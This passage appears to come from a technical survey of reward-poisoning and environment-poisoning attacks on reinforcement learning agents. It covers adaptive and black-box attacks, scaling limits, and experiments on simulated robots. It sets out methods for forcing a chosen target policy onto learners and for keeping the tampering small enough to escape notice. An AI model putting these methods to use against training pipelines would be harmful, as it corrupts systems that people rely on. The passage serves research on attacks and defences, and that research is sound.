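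This bound applies to any ranking of the target states, so it doesn't account for any benefit of starting with the farthest one. In the experiments on chains of 3 to 12 states, the time grew only in proportion to the chain's length. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bound could probably be improved.

The attacker must also be free to make large changes. The attack is guaranteed to work only if the cap on reward changes never takes effect, and the necessary change is inversely proportional to the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the first change in the example above would have to be 1.56 instead of 0.312. The agents in the experiments had a very high learning rate of 0.9, so a single false reward could overwrite most of an entry.

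Seeing the Q table is the hardest condition to meet in practice. The attacker must know every entry at every step, along with the learning rate and the routes through the environment. A customer who clicks on a website's recommendations has none of this information, but someone who runs the computer that trains the agent might.

#### Results on the chain

With a cap of 1 on each reward change, the Fast Adaptive Attack left the table wrong for 30.4 steps on average, compared with 9,430 for the fixed attack at a cap of 0.2. The higher cap explains only a little of the difference, since the best fixed attacks the researchers found improved only slightly as the cap rose. But a cap of 1 is high for this environment, because it lets the attacker cancel the entire reward for reaching the goal.

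The advantage of adapting to the agent's table shrinks quickly as the cap on the attacker's changes falls, and at a cap of 0.1 the adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones. No attack can succeed below a still lower threshold, as a later section explains.

### Designing the attack by reinforcement learning

The Fast Adaptive Attack follows a hand-written plan. Zhang and colleagues also used a second reinforcement learning agent to search for a better one. Choosing reward changes is a Markov decision process whose state is the victim's latest experience and its whole Q table, and whose action is the change to the next reward. The attacking agent tries to make the table produce the target policy as soon as possible.

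A score that records only whether the table is right or wrong is hard to learn from, because almost every early attempt gets the same result. The researchers replaced it with a measure of how far the table still is from the target. For each target state, the attacking agent pays a penalty equal to

[the highest entry among unwanted actions − the highest entry among target actions + a small gap]⁺,

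so it can tell whether a change has helped even when the ranking stays the same. To train the attacking agent, they used TD3, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm for actions that can take any value in a range.

On its own, TD3 never taught the victim all the target actions in any of four tests: a chain of 6 states, a chain of 12 states, and two target policies on a 10 × 10 grid. It learned to force the target actions only in states the victim visits often. The researchers suspect it failed to find the remote target states because it explores by adding random noise to its reward changes.

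TD3 did much better when it started from the Fast Adaptive Attack and learned a correction to each of the attack's reward changes. On the five-state chain with a cap of 1, this refinement reduced the number of steps with a wrong table from 30.4 to 13. On the grid, the benefit differed between two target policies. The target actions formed a path in both. For one policy, the path began in the state farthest from the start. The hand-written plan led the agent there first and the target actions then carried it along the rest of the path, so TD3 could hardly improve on the plan. For the other, the farthest state lay in the middle of the path, and the refined attack needed about 500 steps instead of 1,000.

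The 13 steps don't include the attacker's preparation. TD3 trained against simulated victims for up to 5 million steps (5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each). An attacker would need accurate copies of the environment and the learner before the real attack. With such copies, the attacker can apply the same approach to other learners, including neural networks, as long as it can read everything that determines how the learner will update.

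### Attacking without knowing the environment

Both the fixed and the adaptive attacks require the attacker to know the original rewards and transitions. The U2 attack, from a 2021 paper by Rakhsha and colleagues, removes this requirement. It assumes that many learners train one after another in the same environment, as personal assistants or self-driving systems might. The attacker uses the first learners to study the environment before attacking the rest.

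#### Making the learners explore

The attacker needs data on every action in every state, but the learners control which states they visit and which actions they try. U2 gets them to explore by replacing every reward with 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the learner does. All policies then have the same expected reward, but a learner can't rule out from limited data that an action it has rarely tried is slightly better than the others. A learner that reliably finds good policies therefore has to keep trying such actions.

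The proof compares the coin-flip environment with two others that each differ from it in one state-action pair. The action's reward is higher in one, so every near-optimal policy uses it, and lower in the other, so none does. If a learner rarely tries the action, its experience looks much the same in all three environments, so it will probably choose the same policy in each. That policy cannot be near-optimal in both altered environments, which contradicts the assumption that the learner reliably finds a near-optimal policy.

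The guaranteed number of visits to a state-action pair grows with the square of the learner's accuracy. A learner that gets twice as close to the best score has to try each action about four times as often, so the attacker needs fewer learners if they are accurate. The same result can be used harmlessly to turn any no-regret learner into a tool for collecting data about an environment before anyone has decided how to use the data.

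#### Attacking every plausible environment at once

After each learner, the attacker estimates every reward and transition probability from the data so far and puts a margin of error around each estimate. These ranges define a set of plausible environments that, with high probability, includes the true one.

The attacker then looks for a single reward change that would force the target policy in every environment in the set. The formula for non-target-only attacks makes this easy, since lowering an unwanted reward by more than the minimum never spoils the attack. The attacker only has to use the worst case for each term:

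Δ(s, a) = [highest plausible Q(s, a) − lowest plausible V(s) + ε/(lowest plausible μ)]⁺

In the two-state example, the exact reduction is 1.0. An attacker who knows only that Q exceeds V by at most 0.9 and that μ is at least 0.4 would lower the reward by 0.9 + 0.1/0.4 = 1.15. The learner still learns the target policy, and the attacker subtracts the extra 0.15 only at off-target steps.

Exploration stops once the attacker is sure that no reduction exceeds the exact one by more than a chosen amount, m. A smaller m lowers the cost of the later attack but requires more learners for exploration. The attacker alters all of these early learners' rewards without teaching them the target, which adds to the total cost. However, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the total number of learners, so their share of the cost becomes negligible when the population is large enough. The average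 cost is then at most the guarantee for an attacker who knew the environment from the start, plus m times the share of off-target steps.

The population U2 needs can be enormous. Consider an environment with two states, two actions, rewards of 0 and 1 with noise of standard deviation 1, a discount of 0.9 and a million learners. With m = 0.1 and a 5% allowance for error in the estimates, the attacker can't meet the stopping rule until it has seen every state-action pair more than two billion times. With m = 1, the number is still more than 20 million. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how much sooner an attacker could safely stop. U2 does show that a population of learners isn't protected merely because the attacker doesn't know the environment.

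An attacker who has watched many learners train can calculate the reductions from those observations instead of using coin flips. This method fits the paper's example of a dishonest seller better than the full attack does, because the seller can watch a platform for years but cannot replace every reward that the platform's ranking system receives. Most of those rewards come from other people's clicks and purchases.

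### Learning the attack as training goes on

Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, object that it is hard to decide when U2 should switch from exploring to attacking. Their attacker starts with a rough attack on a single learner and improves it after every batch of experience, so the method has no separate phases.

This attacker alters both the rewards and the next states the learner observes. For each state-action pair, the attacker chooses how often to replace the observed next state with one picked at random from the states the action can lead to. Suppose an action leads to state A with probability 0.9 and state B with probability 0.1. If the attacker replaces half of the observations, these probabilities appear to be 0.7 and 0.3. The attacker doesn't need to know the true probabilities, only which next states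 are possible. The method is crude, though, because even replacing every observation would only make A and B look equally likely.

The attack minimises the squared changes to rewards plus the squared replacement rates, plus a penalty wherever the target action's Q value doesn't exceed another action's by the margin. The penalty grows over time, so the attack can miss the margin early on but not later.

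The usual way to solve such a problem is to follow its gradient, the direction in which small adjustments help most. This is difficult if the Bellman equation also becomes a penalty, because the penalty would be the square of an expression that contains an average over next states. Estimating the penalty's gradient without bias requires two independent next states for the same action, but a running environment supplies only one.

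Li and colleagues get around this by splitting the problem in two. After each observation, the inner part moves the poisoned reward slightly toward the value that makes the Bellman equation hold for the attacker's current choice of Q values. The outer part adjusts the Q values and replacement rates to keep the changes small and correct any shortfall in the margin. Each adjustment needs only one observed next state.

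The researchers tested the method in a small maze against a Q-learner with a discount of 0.9. The agent received a reward of -1 for each move, -5 for entering a grey cell, and 10 for reaching the goal. Whenever it tried to move, it had a 70% chance of staying where it was. Without an attack, it would go right from the first cell. The attacker wanted it to go down instead, through the grey cells. On average over five runs, the agent learned to go down, and the Q value of that action exceeded the alternative's by the intended margin of 1.0. When the researchers put more weight on keeping the replacement rates low, the attack relied more on changing rewards.

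The test was easier than a real attack because the simulator produced one transition for every action in every state in each round, so the attacker never had to wait for the agent to reach a remote part of the maze. U2's entire first phase addresses that problem. The transitions were also separate, so a false next state had no consequences. In continuous training, an agent that is told it has moved to one cell when it is really in another will soon receive observations that don't match the cell it was told.

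Li and colleagues leave open whether the method always converges. Even when it does, the attack may still require a lot of intervention. In the maze, the attack worked partly by raising the reward for the target action, so the attacker has to keep changing rewards after the agent has learned to go down.

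## Why the finite-state algorithms do not scale

Almost every environment in the last two sections has a hundred states or fewer. A robot's joint angles and a car's speed can take any value in a range, so no table can list them all. Xu and Singh (2023) argue in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the earlier attack problems grow with the number of states and actions and become impossible to solve in such environments. There are several obstacles besides size, and some would stop even an attacker with unlimited computing power.

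### The size of the table

Rakhsha and colleagues timed four planning attacks on chains of different lengths, with two actions in each state. The times are in seconds.

| What the attacker may change | 4 states | 20 states | 50 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rewards | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Non-target rewards and transitions | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| All transitions | 3.09 | 14.98 | 46.02 | 126.97 |
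| All rewards and transitions | 8.35 | 42.45 | 116.01 | 273.20 |

The unrestricted joint attack is slow because it solves the non-target-only problem from many starting points. Trying fewer starting points saves time but may produce an attack that makes larger changes to the environment. The running time per state grows only slightly, from 2.1 seconds on the shortest chain to 2.7 on the longest. The rewards-only attack is much faster, but its running time more than quadruples between 50 and 100 states, probably because each neighbour's condition involves the rewards in every state, so doubling the number of states quadruples the number of coefficients.

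The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. If six numbers describe a machine and the attacker divides the range of each into 20 bins, there are 20⁶, or 64 million, states. At 2.7 seconds per state, the joint attack would take about 5.5 years, although this is a rough extrapolation from chains of at most 100 states and could be far off. A full table of transitions for two actions would have about 8 × 10¹⁵ entries and take up 65 petabytes at eight bytes per entry. A seventh variable would multiply the number of states by 20 and the number of entries by 400.

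These figures are too pessimistic for an attacker who leaves the target actions alone. The same extrapolation gives about nine days for the non-target-only joint attack, and that problem splits into 64 million independent pieces that many computers can share. In most physical systems an action can lead to only a few nearby states, so the attacker also doesn't have to store the zero transition probabilities. But the pieces are independent only once the attacker knows how long the target policy takes, on average, to return to each state. To find the travel times to a single state, the attacker has to solve a linear system with 64 million unknowns, and there is one such system for every state.

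Coarser bins make the problem smaller. With five bins per variable, there are 15,625 states, and the joint attack would take about twelve hours. But coarser bins also make the model less accurate. The next bin the machine enters depends on its position within its current bin, which depends on how it got there. The binned environment is therefore no longer a Markov decision process, and an attack that succeeds in the model can fail on the machine.

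### A margin that grows with the number of states

In the formula for the non-target-only attack, the margin ε adds ε/μ to the penalty for each unwanted action, where μ is the share of time that the neighbour policy spends in the state where it deviates. If that policy visits N states equally often, μ is about 1/N and the extra penalty is about εN. With ε = 0.1, the extra penalty is about 10 for 100 states and 6.4 million for 64 million states, even if the original rewards all lie between 0 and 1.

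The penalty is so large because the definition requires a wrong action in just one of 64 million states to lower the agent's average reward by 0.1. When states are continuous, the share of time spent in any single state is normally zero. Changing the action there has no effect on average reward, so no finite penalty can create a margin.

Ma and colleagues avoid this by requiring a fixed gap of ε in Q at each state. Their bounds on the cost of an attack contain no visit shares, and an attacker who adopts their definition gives up little against a no-regret learner. Under average reward, the earlier bound on off-target steps becomes

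expected number of off-target steps ≤ (expected Regret(T) + 2‖V‖) / ε.

The number of states no longer appears in the margin, although it can still affect the regret.

The attacker loses the target policy's large lead in score over every rival. A policy that is wrong in a single state now trails the target by only about ε/N, so a learner could settle on it with almost no loss. The fixed gap still limits how much time the learner spends off target. If the gap is 0.1 and a policy scores within 0.01 of the target, that policy takes off-target actions at most 10% of the time, which is probably enough for most attackers.

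### Continuous actions leave no gap

Requiring a fixed Q-value gap in each state still fails when the actions are continuous. Suppose the agent chooses a steering angle, and the Q value falls by the square of the angle's distance from the target. An angle 0.1 from the target has a Q value only 0.01 below the target's, and at a distance of 0.01 the difference is 0.0001. Some angle is therefore close enough to the target to violate any positive gap the attacker demands. The same holds whenever Q varies continuously with the action.

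An attacker could break the continuity by penalising every action except the exact target. This creates a gap in theory, but a learner that chooses from a continuous range will almost never hit the target exactly. It will receive the same penalty however far it misses, so it can't use the penalty to tell which way to move.

Xu and Singh tested a looser version, which penalises only actions farther than a radius r from the target. If r is large, the learner can settle on any action inside the radius, including one that is no use to the attacker. If r is small, the learner rarely finds the region. With six controls that each range from −1 to 1, and a target that isn't near the edge of the range, a random action comes within 0.1 of the target on every control only about once in a million tries. Xu and Singh note that no radius may avoid both problems. On a simulated running robot, both radii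 they tried did worse than a penalty that grows with distance.

The usual measure of success, average mismatch, has the same flaw. It counts every action that differs from the target, however slightly, so an agent that always misses the attacker's chosen steering angle by a thousandth of a degree would have a mismatch of 100%. Xu and Singh instead measure the distance between the agent's action and the target, divided by the largest possible distance.

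A uniform gap also appears in the work of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, who replace the table with a list of features. They say their analysis extends to continuous states and actions if a density replaces the visit shares. This is plausible for states, but for actions it runs into the steering problem. If the features vary continuously with the action, so does Q, and the largest achievable gap is at most zero. Their test would then classify every such environment as impossible to attack with little perturbation. They nevertheless report successful attacks with little perturbation on continuous control tasks, so the positive gaps in those experiments probably come from comparing the target with a finite set of actions.

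### Quantities the attacker cannot calculate

To find the smallest change, an attacker needs the target policy's state values, the visit shares and, for attacks on transitions, the travel times. The attacker can compute these in a small environment by solving linear equations, but seldom has the equations for a large one. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) notes that an attacker might know all the parameters of a tabular environment but could hardly know those of a large environment or a modern deep learning system. Building a model by trial and error can also be too expensive, as in the paper's example of market making, where every experiment is a real trade.

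In *Spiking Pitch Black*, Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022) describe a further gap in the attacker's knowledge. Their attacker cannot edit individual transition probabilities and instead adjusts physical properties of the environment, such as friction or gravity. It would need to know how each adjustment changes the environment's dynamics, as well as the dynamics themselves and the learner's algorithm. The researchers consider the effects of these adjustments hopeless to learn in advance. Adding friction also affects target and non-target actions alike, so the attacker can't use the attacks that keep the total attack cost low against an online learner, which change only non-target actions.

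Estimating the missing quantities takes a lot of data. An attacker needs roughly 100 visits to a state to estimate its visit share to within about 10%. For 64 million equally visited states, that is 6.4 billion steps. Small errors also add up over long horizons. At a discount of 0.99, overestimating every reward by 0.01 raises every Q value by 1. The attack by Ma and colleagues on stored data also needs a large dataset, with at least one record for every pair of state and action.

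However, the attacker needs exact values only to keep the changes small. If the original rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount is 0.99, no Q value can exceed 100 and no state value can fall below zero. Lowering the reward of every unwanted action by 100 plus the margin therefore forces any target policy in any finite environment, even if the attacker knows nothing else about it. The main drawback is the size of the change, since a penalty a hundred times the largest original reward would be easy to notice.

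### Guarantees that do not cover deep learners

Rakhsha and colleagues assume that every policy visits every state, and Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent acting at random would try every action in every state infinitely often. When the state is a set of real numbers and the motion is noisy, an agent practically never returns to exactly the same state. Both assumptions must therefore be restated for regions of states, and what the agent learns about a region depends on how it generalises from one state to another.

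The attacks on online learners also rely on the learner's guarantee, which weakens as the environment grows. UCRL's regret bound is proportional to the number of states. With rewards between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed the number of steps by much, so the bound is informative only once it falls below that number. For 64 million states and two actions, this takes about 5 × 10²⁰ steps, or about 15 million years at a million steps per second, even if the agent could travel between any two states in a single step. The bound describes the worst case, so a real learner might adopt the target far sooner, but the bound is no longer a reason to expect that. Learners that explore only by random moves can do even worse, as the exponential delays on Zhang and colleagues' chains showed.

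Deep learners usually have no such bound, so Xu and Singh instead assume that an efficient learner will very probably take near-optimal actions for most of its training in a suitable class of environments, and that the poisoned environment belongs to this class. They argue that designers build learning algorithms to work in many environments, and that a poisoned environment with smooth penalties should be no harder than most. Their experiments support this for the learners and tasks they tried. But designers test learners on environments that people care about, which don't include poisoned ones, so whether an attack works on a new learner still has to be determined by experiment.

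### Networks that tie states together

A table has a separate entry for each state-action pair, so the attacker can change one entry at a time. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so one false reward changes its output for many states.

When states share weights, changing the reward in one state also changes the learner's value estimates in others. Suppose the state is a number x, the learner estimates the value of the action "right" as w · x, and its learning rate is 0.1. If the attacker lowers one reward for "right" at x = 2 by 1, the update lowers w by an extra 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2. This lowers the estimate by an extra 0.4 at x = 2, and by an extra 0.2 at x = 1, where the attacker changed nothing. If "right" is an unwanted action at x = 2 but the target action at x = 1, the attack has also made the target action look worse. Non-target-only attacks are simple because they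 keep the values of the target actions constant, but with shared weights they still change the learner's estimates of those values.

Some target policies can't be taught because the learner can't represent them. Suppose the learner models its score for "left" minus its score for "right" as a straight line, w · x + b, and the attacker wants it to go left at x = 1, right at x = 2 and left again at x = 3. A straight line can't be positive, then negative, then positive again, so no rewards will produce this policy. A table can represent any policy, and a large network can represent almost any policy in principle, but training the network may not find the target. Attackers can improve their chances by training an agent and using its policy as the target, as Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues and Xu and Singh do. A similar learner can then probably represent the target, although the victim still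 has to learn it from the poisoned rewards.

When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the attacker can calculate these side effects in advance, but few realistic environments have such features. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use a neural network to learn approximate features, and they caution that a guarantee that holds under the learned features may not hold in the original environment.

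### Keeping track of the learner

In an adaptive attack, the attacker's planning problem also includes the learner's state. For a Q-learner on the five-state chain, that state is a table of 10 numbers, but a small neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units has nearly 70,000 weights. Many deep learners also train on stored past experience, so predicting the next update exactly requires knowing what is stored and which items the learner will draw.

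Sun and colleagues formulate the exact problem for an attacker who alters a learner's experience batch by batch and may alter only a limited number of batches. Solving it directly is impractical. The attacker has to plan for future experience, which depends on the policy that the attack is changing. Choosing which batches to alter resembles problems that are NP-hard in general. Because the learner solves an optimisation problem after each batch, the combined problem is also not convex. Sun and colleagues instead use an approximation in which the attacker keeps an imitation of the learner's policy and uses it to predict the next update.

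Xu and colleagues train a network to compress the victim's recent behaviour into a short list of numbers, and the attacker bases each change on that list. This makes the attack practical in continuous environments, but the attacker cannot respond to anything the list leaves out. A fixed attack avoids this problem because it does not adapt to the victim's behaviour.

### An exception: linear motion and quadratic costs

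Continuous states don't always prevent an exact calculation. Ma and colleagues also attack the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems in which the next state is a linear function of the present state s and the control a:

s′ = As + Ba + noise

Here A and B are matrices, and the reward is minus a quadratic cost,

½ sᵀWs + wᵀs + aᵀUa + c,

where the matrix W and the vector w set the cost of each state, the matrix U sets the cost of large controls, and c is a constant. The best policy for such a system is always linear, a = Ks + k. The victim estimates A and B from recorded motion and the cost from recorded rewards, then calculates K and k.

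The attacker edits only the recorded rewards, so the estimates of A and B stay the same. For a policy to be the best one, its matrix K must satisfy

(U + γBᵀXB) K = −γBᵀXA,

where X describes how future costs depend on the state. If K were unknown, this equation would multiply unknowns together. But the attacker has already chosen the target K, which leaves an equation that is linear in U and X. The other conditions simplify in the same way, as they did in the attack on tables.

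The victim accepts only valid costs: W must not reward the agent for moving ever farther away, and every control must cost something. The attacker's optimisation problem therefore contains a second one, in which the victim fits a cost under these conditions. Ma and colleagues remove this inner problem by requiring that an ordinary least-squares fit to the poisoned rewards already gives a valid cost. The resulting problem is convex. The added requirement can rule out the smallest effective attack, but any solution found will work.

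One test of the attack used a simulated vehicle with four state variables (position and velocity in two dimensions) and two controls (the force in each direction). The original rewards drive the vehicle to the point (0, 0), and the attacker wanted it to stop near (0, 1). The victim learned from 400 records with altered rewards, and its policy matched the target to the precision reported. The changes had a norm of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards, which is a typical change of about 0.04 to rewards with a typical size of 5.6.

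The calculation is feasible because the system has few parameters. A table with 20 bins for each of the six variables would have 64 million state-action pairs, while the regulator has 24 parameters for the motion and 18 for the cost. The regulator also avoids the continuous-action problem without requiring a gap between the best action and the others. Every control adds to the cost, so the Q value curves downwards on all sides of a single best force. In this experiment, the victim's minimum cost on controls guarantees that a force 0.1 away from the best one lowers the Q value by at least 0.0001. That difference would be too small for a fixed margin, but it is enough for a victim that calculates the best force exactly.

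In return, the attacker can choose only target policies that are linear and optimal for some valid cost. Ma and colleagues ensured this by writing down a cost that favours the new destination and using the policy it produces. Their test was also an easy one, because the target's K is almost identical to the original and only the constant push k differs. The attack therefore changed where the vehicle goes but not how it responds to being off course. The method could not make the vehicle turn left in one area and right in another if that required a nonlinear policy.

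### Computation, data and definitions

Only some of these obstacles are computational. Cheaper computing weakens those, which include the run times, the storage of transitions and the search for an adaptive attack. A defender shouldn't rely on them for long, especially since the computation for non-target-only attacks is easy to split among many machines.

Other obstacles are statistical. An attacker with too little data can't estimate values and visit shares accurately, and a victim with too little experience won't find the target policy in a large environment. More data helps with both problems. Without it, the attacker can use larger penalties to compensate for poor estimates, but has no similar way to compensate for a victim that learns slowly. Shared weights are a different kind of obstacle, because whether a network can represent a target policy depends on its design.

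The score margin and the gap between continuous actions are problems with how the attack is defined. More computing power or data would not help, because the problem as stated has no solution. The attacker has to settle for a weaker goal, either a fixed gap in each state or actions close to the target instead of identical to it. This makes little practical difference, since a car that steers within half a degree of the attacker's choice is about as dangerous as one that matches it exactly. However, the neighbour lemma and the count of off-target steps both assume that the target scores higher than the alternatives by a clear margin, so they cannot guarantee that an attack on a continuous learner will succeed.

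## Attacks on deep reinforcement learning in continuous environments

An attacker usually can't calculate the smallest change that would make a neural network learn the target policy in a continuous environment. The attacks that succeed in this setting work without finding this minimum. Most of them also restrict which targets the attacker can choose or require detailed knowledge of the victim.

### A penalty for distance from the target

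The adaptive target attack, which Xu and Singh introduced in 2023, needs no model of the environment. It lowers the agent's reward according to how far the agent's action is from the target action. If the agent chooses from a finite list, the distance d(a, b) is 0 when two actions are the same and 1 when they differ. If actions are continuous, d(a, b) is the straight-line distance between them divided by the largest distance between any two actions, so it also lies between 0 and 1. The agent then receives

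R(s, a) − Δ · d(a, π†(s)),

where Δ is the largest possible penalty. For example, if a steering control runs from −1 to 1, the target is 0 and Δ is 50, steering at 0.2 costs the agent 50 × 0.1 = 5.

The attacker only has to see each state and action, look up the target action and subtract the penalty from the reward before the agent receives it. This is a non-target-only attack with the same rule in every state. The penalty doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so despite its name, the attack is not adaptive in the sense used in earlier sections.

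That uniform rule makes the attack less precise. The exact formula for finite environments gives each unwanted action its own reduction, while the adaptive target attack has a single Δ for the whole environment. As in that formula, each penalty has to cancel the unwanted action's advantage over the target. With Q and V as the target policy's values under the original rewards, the target is optimal if

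Δ · d(a, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) − V(s), for every state s and action a.

If one state needs a penalty of 50 and all the others need 1, the attacker has to use 50 everywhere. An attacker who doesn't know Q or V can't calculate this threshold and has to guess. Xu and Singh tried several values of Δ and found that when it was very small, the agent sometimes behaved almost as if there were no attack.

When actions are continuous, a penalty that grows linearly with distance from the target action can make that action exactly optimal. Suppose steering further right raises Q by 3 per unit. The penalty rises by Δ/2 per unit, so any Δ above 6 makes the target angle of 0 the best choice. A penalty on the squared distance would put the best angle at 6/Δ, which is still 0.1 when Δ is 60.

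### A guarantee that depends on the learner

Xu and Singh's efficiency theorem uses a precise version of the assumption described in the previous section: in a suitable environment, an efficient learner keeps its average distance from the optimal actions below a small number δ over T steps of training, with probability at least 1 − p. If the poisoned environment is suitable and the target policy is optimal in it, then

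the expected average distance from the target is at most δ + p,

and the expected total change to the rewards is at most (δ + p) · T · Δ.

The average distance is at most δ with probability 1 − p and never exceeds 1, so its expected value is at most δ + p. Each reward changes by Δ times the distance at that step, so the total change is Δ times the total distance. For a run of 600,000 steps with Δ = 50, δ = 0.1 and p = 0.01, the expected average distance is at most 0.11 and the expected average change per step is at most 5.5.

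The bound applies to a run of fixed length. For a no-regret learner in a finite environment, the average cost of a non-target-only attack shrinks towards zero as training continues, but this theorem does not guarantee that. A learner that keeps adding random noise to its actions keeps incurring penalties.

Xu and Singh also prove that, among attacks that change each reward by at most Δ · d, this attack gives the target the largest lead over its closest rival. It does this by lowering every rival's score as much as that limit allows.

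A later version of the work, *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2025), describes the attack as effective against any efficient learning algorithm. This claim depends on the same kind of assumption about learners.

### Results on simulated robots and control tasks

Xu and Singh attacked four widely used deep learning algorithms, using three kinds of target policy. Random targets were randomly generated, expert targets were the best policies an efficient learner could find, and medium targets performed about halfway between the two. The table gives the average distance between the agent's actions and the target's during training, over ten runs. In Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) and CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), the agent chooses from a finite list of actions, so the distance is the share of steps on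 which its action differed from the target's. Hopper and Walker2d, simulated robots with one and two legs, have continuous actions.

| Task and victim | Δ | No attack (random / medium / expert target) | Under attack (random / medium / expert target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, double dueling DQN | 5 | 0.68 / 0.36 / 0.33 | 0.02 / 0.08 / 0.09 |
| CartPole, dueling DQN | 5 | 0.53 / 0.41 / 0.44 | 0.11 / 0.23 / 0.24 |
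| Hopper, DDPG | 20 | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.08 / 0.17 / 0.21 |
| Walker2d, SAC | 30 | 0.31 / 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.10 / 0.33 / 0.30 |

The attack moved the agent towards the target in all twelve cases, but by very different amounts. In Acrobot, the agent took the target action at least 91% of the time. In Walker2d, its actions were on average about 0.3 away from the medium and expert targets. Two actions drawn uniformly at random are about 0.4 apart on this scale, so the agent followed those targets only loosely, although the average includes the early steps before it had learned much.

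Random target policies were the easiest to teach in every task, even though they perform worst under the original rewards and so should need the largest penalties. Perhaps a randomly generated network's actions are easy to learn because they barely change with the state, while a skilled policy has to react quickly.

Some of these reward changes were large compared with the rewards themselves, although Xu and Singh describe the attacker's budgets as limited. For the medium target in Walker2d, the average change was 9.9 per step. The expert policy scored 4,622 per episode, or about 4.6 per step over a full episode of 1,000 steps. Anyone monitoring the rewards would probably notice changes of this size.

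Further tests limited the total amount by which the attacker could change rewards. The tasks were MountainCar, in which a weak car has to build up speed to leave a valley, and HalfCheetah, a running robot. When the limit was not too small, the agent's actions stayed near the target long after the penalties ended, because it seldom tried actions far from the target and so seldom observed that their rewards were back to normal. A "greedy" attack for finite action sets, which also raised the reward for every target action, did worse with the same limit. It altered every reward, so it reached the limit early, and from then on each target action gave the agent less reward than it had learned to expect.

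### Choosing which updates to poison

The adaptive target attack requires an attacker who is ready to intervene at every step. Sun and colleagues instead consider an attacker who can tamper with only a limited number of training batches, each by a limited amount. Their attack, VA2C-P (Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Critic Poison), targets policy-gradient learners, which directly adjust the probability of each action. These learners collect a batch of experience with their current policy, update the policy and then discard the batch.

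For each batch, the attacker

1. predicts the learner's next policy if the batch stays clean;
2. searches for the permitted change that would bring the next policy closest to the target;
3. measures how far this change would shift the next policy;
4. poisons the batch if the shift ranks high enough among those seen so far.

The cut-off in the last step depends on how much of the budget is left. If the attacker may still poison 12 of the remaining 60 batches, they poison the current one only if its shift is in the top 20%. The aim is to save the budget for when the learner is easiest to influence. To measure this, Sun and colleagues define a "stability radius", the smallest change to a batch that shifts the next policy by more than a chosen amount.

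This method accounts for only the next update, so it can miss long-term effects. Sun and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants to reduce the agent's rewards. Luring the agent into an action with a low immediate reward can backfire if that action eventually leads to a much higher reward. In some of their tests, random poisoning even helped the agent. To judge long-term effects better, such an attacker trains a second network, the "adversarial critic", on the agent's true experience.

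The attacker also has to know more about the victim. In the white-box version, the attacker copies the learner's network before every update. In the black-box version, which was less effective, the attacker maintains an imitation of the network but still needs to know which learning algorithm the learner uses.

Sun and colleagues tested reward-reducing attacks on tasks as complex as HalfCheetah, but tested targeted attacks only on CartPole and LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. In both, the target policy was to always go right. VA2C-P taught this policy whether it altered the observed states, the actions or the rewards. An older method, which nudges each observation until the victim favours the target action, mostly failed. Policy-gradient learners sample actions from a probability distribution, so raising the target action's probability to 0.51 still leaves the agent doing something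 else 49% of the time.

A policy of always going right ignores the state, so these tests show little about whether VA2C-P could teach a policy whose actions depend on the state. Xu and Singh compared VA2C-P with the adaptive target attack on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, again with a target policy that always takes the same action. The two attacks were about equally effective, but the adaptive target attack ran about 50 times faster, even though it followed VA2C-P's budget rules, which it was not designed for.

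### Changing the physics of the environment

Some attackers can't tamper with the rewards, because a robot, for example, may calculate its own from built-in sensors that outsiders can't access. In *Transferable Environment Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) therefore study an attacker who changes only how the environment responds to actions. Their method builds on "behaviour cultivation", an earlier technique for teaching a policy by adjusting the learner's surroundings.

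The test environment is a small grid of hilly terrain. The chance of moving successfully from one cell to the next depends on their relative heights, and the attacker can raise or lower cells. The attacker is itself a reinforcement learning agent. At regular intervals it observes the victim's policy, adjusts the heights, and lets the victim train.

A single cost measures both how far the victim is from the target and how much the terrain has changed. Given the current state and action, the chance that the victim lands in s′ and then takes a′ is

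P(s′, a′ | s, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · π(a′ | s′),

where T gives the transition probabilities. The attacker compares this with the ideal case, in which the agent follows the target policy on unaltered terrain. The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ P · log(P/P_ideal), a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the cost splits into a part for changed transitions and a part for the victim's remaining mistakes. Reducing a move's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, adds about 0.31 each time the agent makes that move.

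The target policy specifies actions only for chosen states, such as those along a path. On the hilly grid, the victim learned 95% of the target actions by the end of training. A refined version of Zhang and colleagues' Fast Adaptive Attack, which alters rewards, reached 85%. The two attacks change different things, so the comparison doesn't show which one interferes less. In a second grid, the environment attack made a large change, raising the chance of staying put in some cells by 0.793.

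The attacker practised on a "proxy", a learner whose algorithm they knew, and then attacked victims that used other algorithms. For all combinations of three tabular algorithms, the attack achieved more than 80% of the target actions within 3,000 steps. Xu and colleagues argue that this worked because the environment determines which policy is optimal, while the algorithm affects only how quickly the agent finds it. The attacker still had to know the environment's transitions.

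A 2022 attack by Xu and colleagues, from the same research group, removes that requirement. A network called an encoder turns the victim's states and actions into the short list of numbers described in the previous section. Two other networks must use this list to predict the victim's actions and the environment's next states. They are tested on a different run from the same stage of training, so the list has to capture the victim's general behaviour rather than the details of one run. The attacker then chooses changes that make the victim's list resemble the list for the target behaviour.

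The attacker minimizes a weighted sum of the difference between the lists and the change to the environment. In the hilly grid, moving half of the weight to the environmental change reduced that change from about 21.6 to 16.1. A successful attack also became harder to learn, taking 300 practice episodes when the environmental change had a weight of 0.1 and 800 when it had a weight of 0.5.

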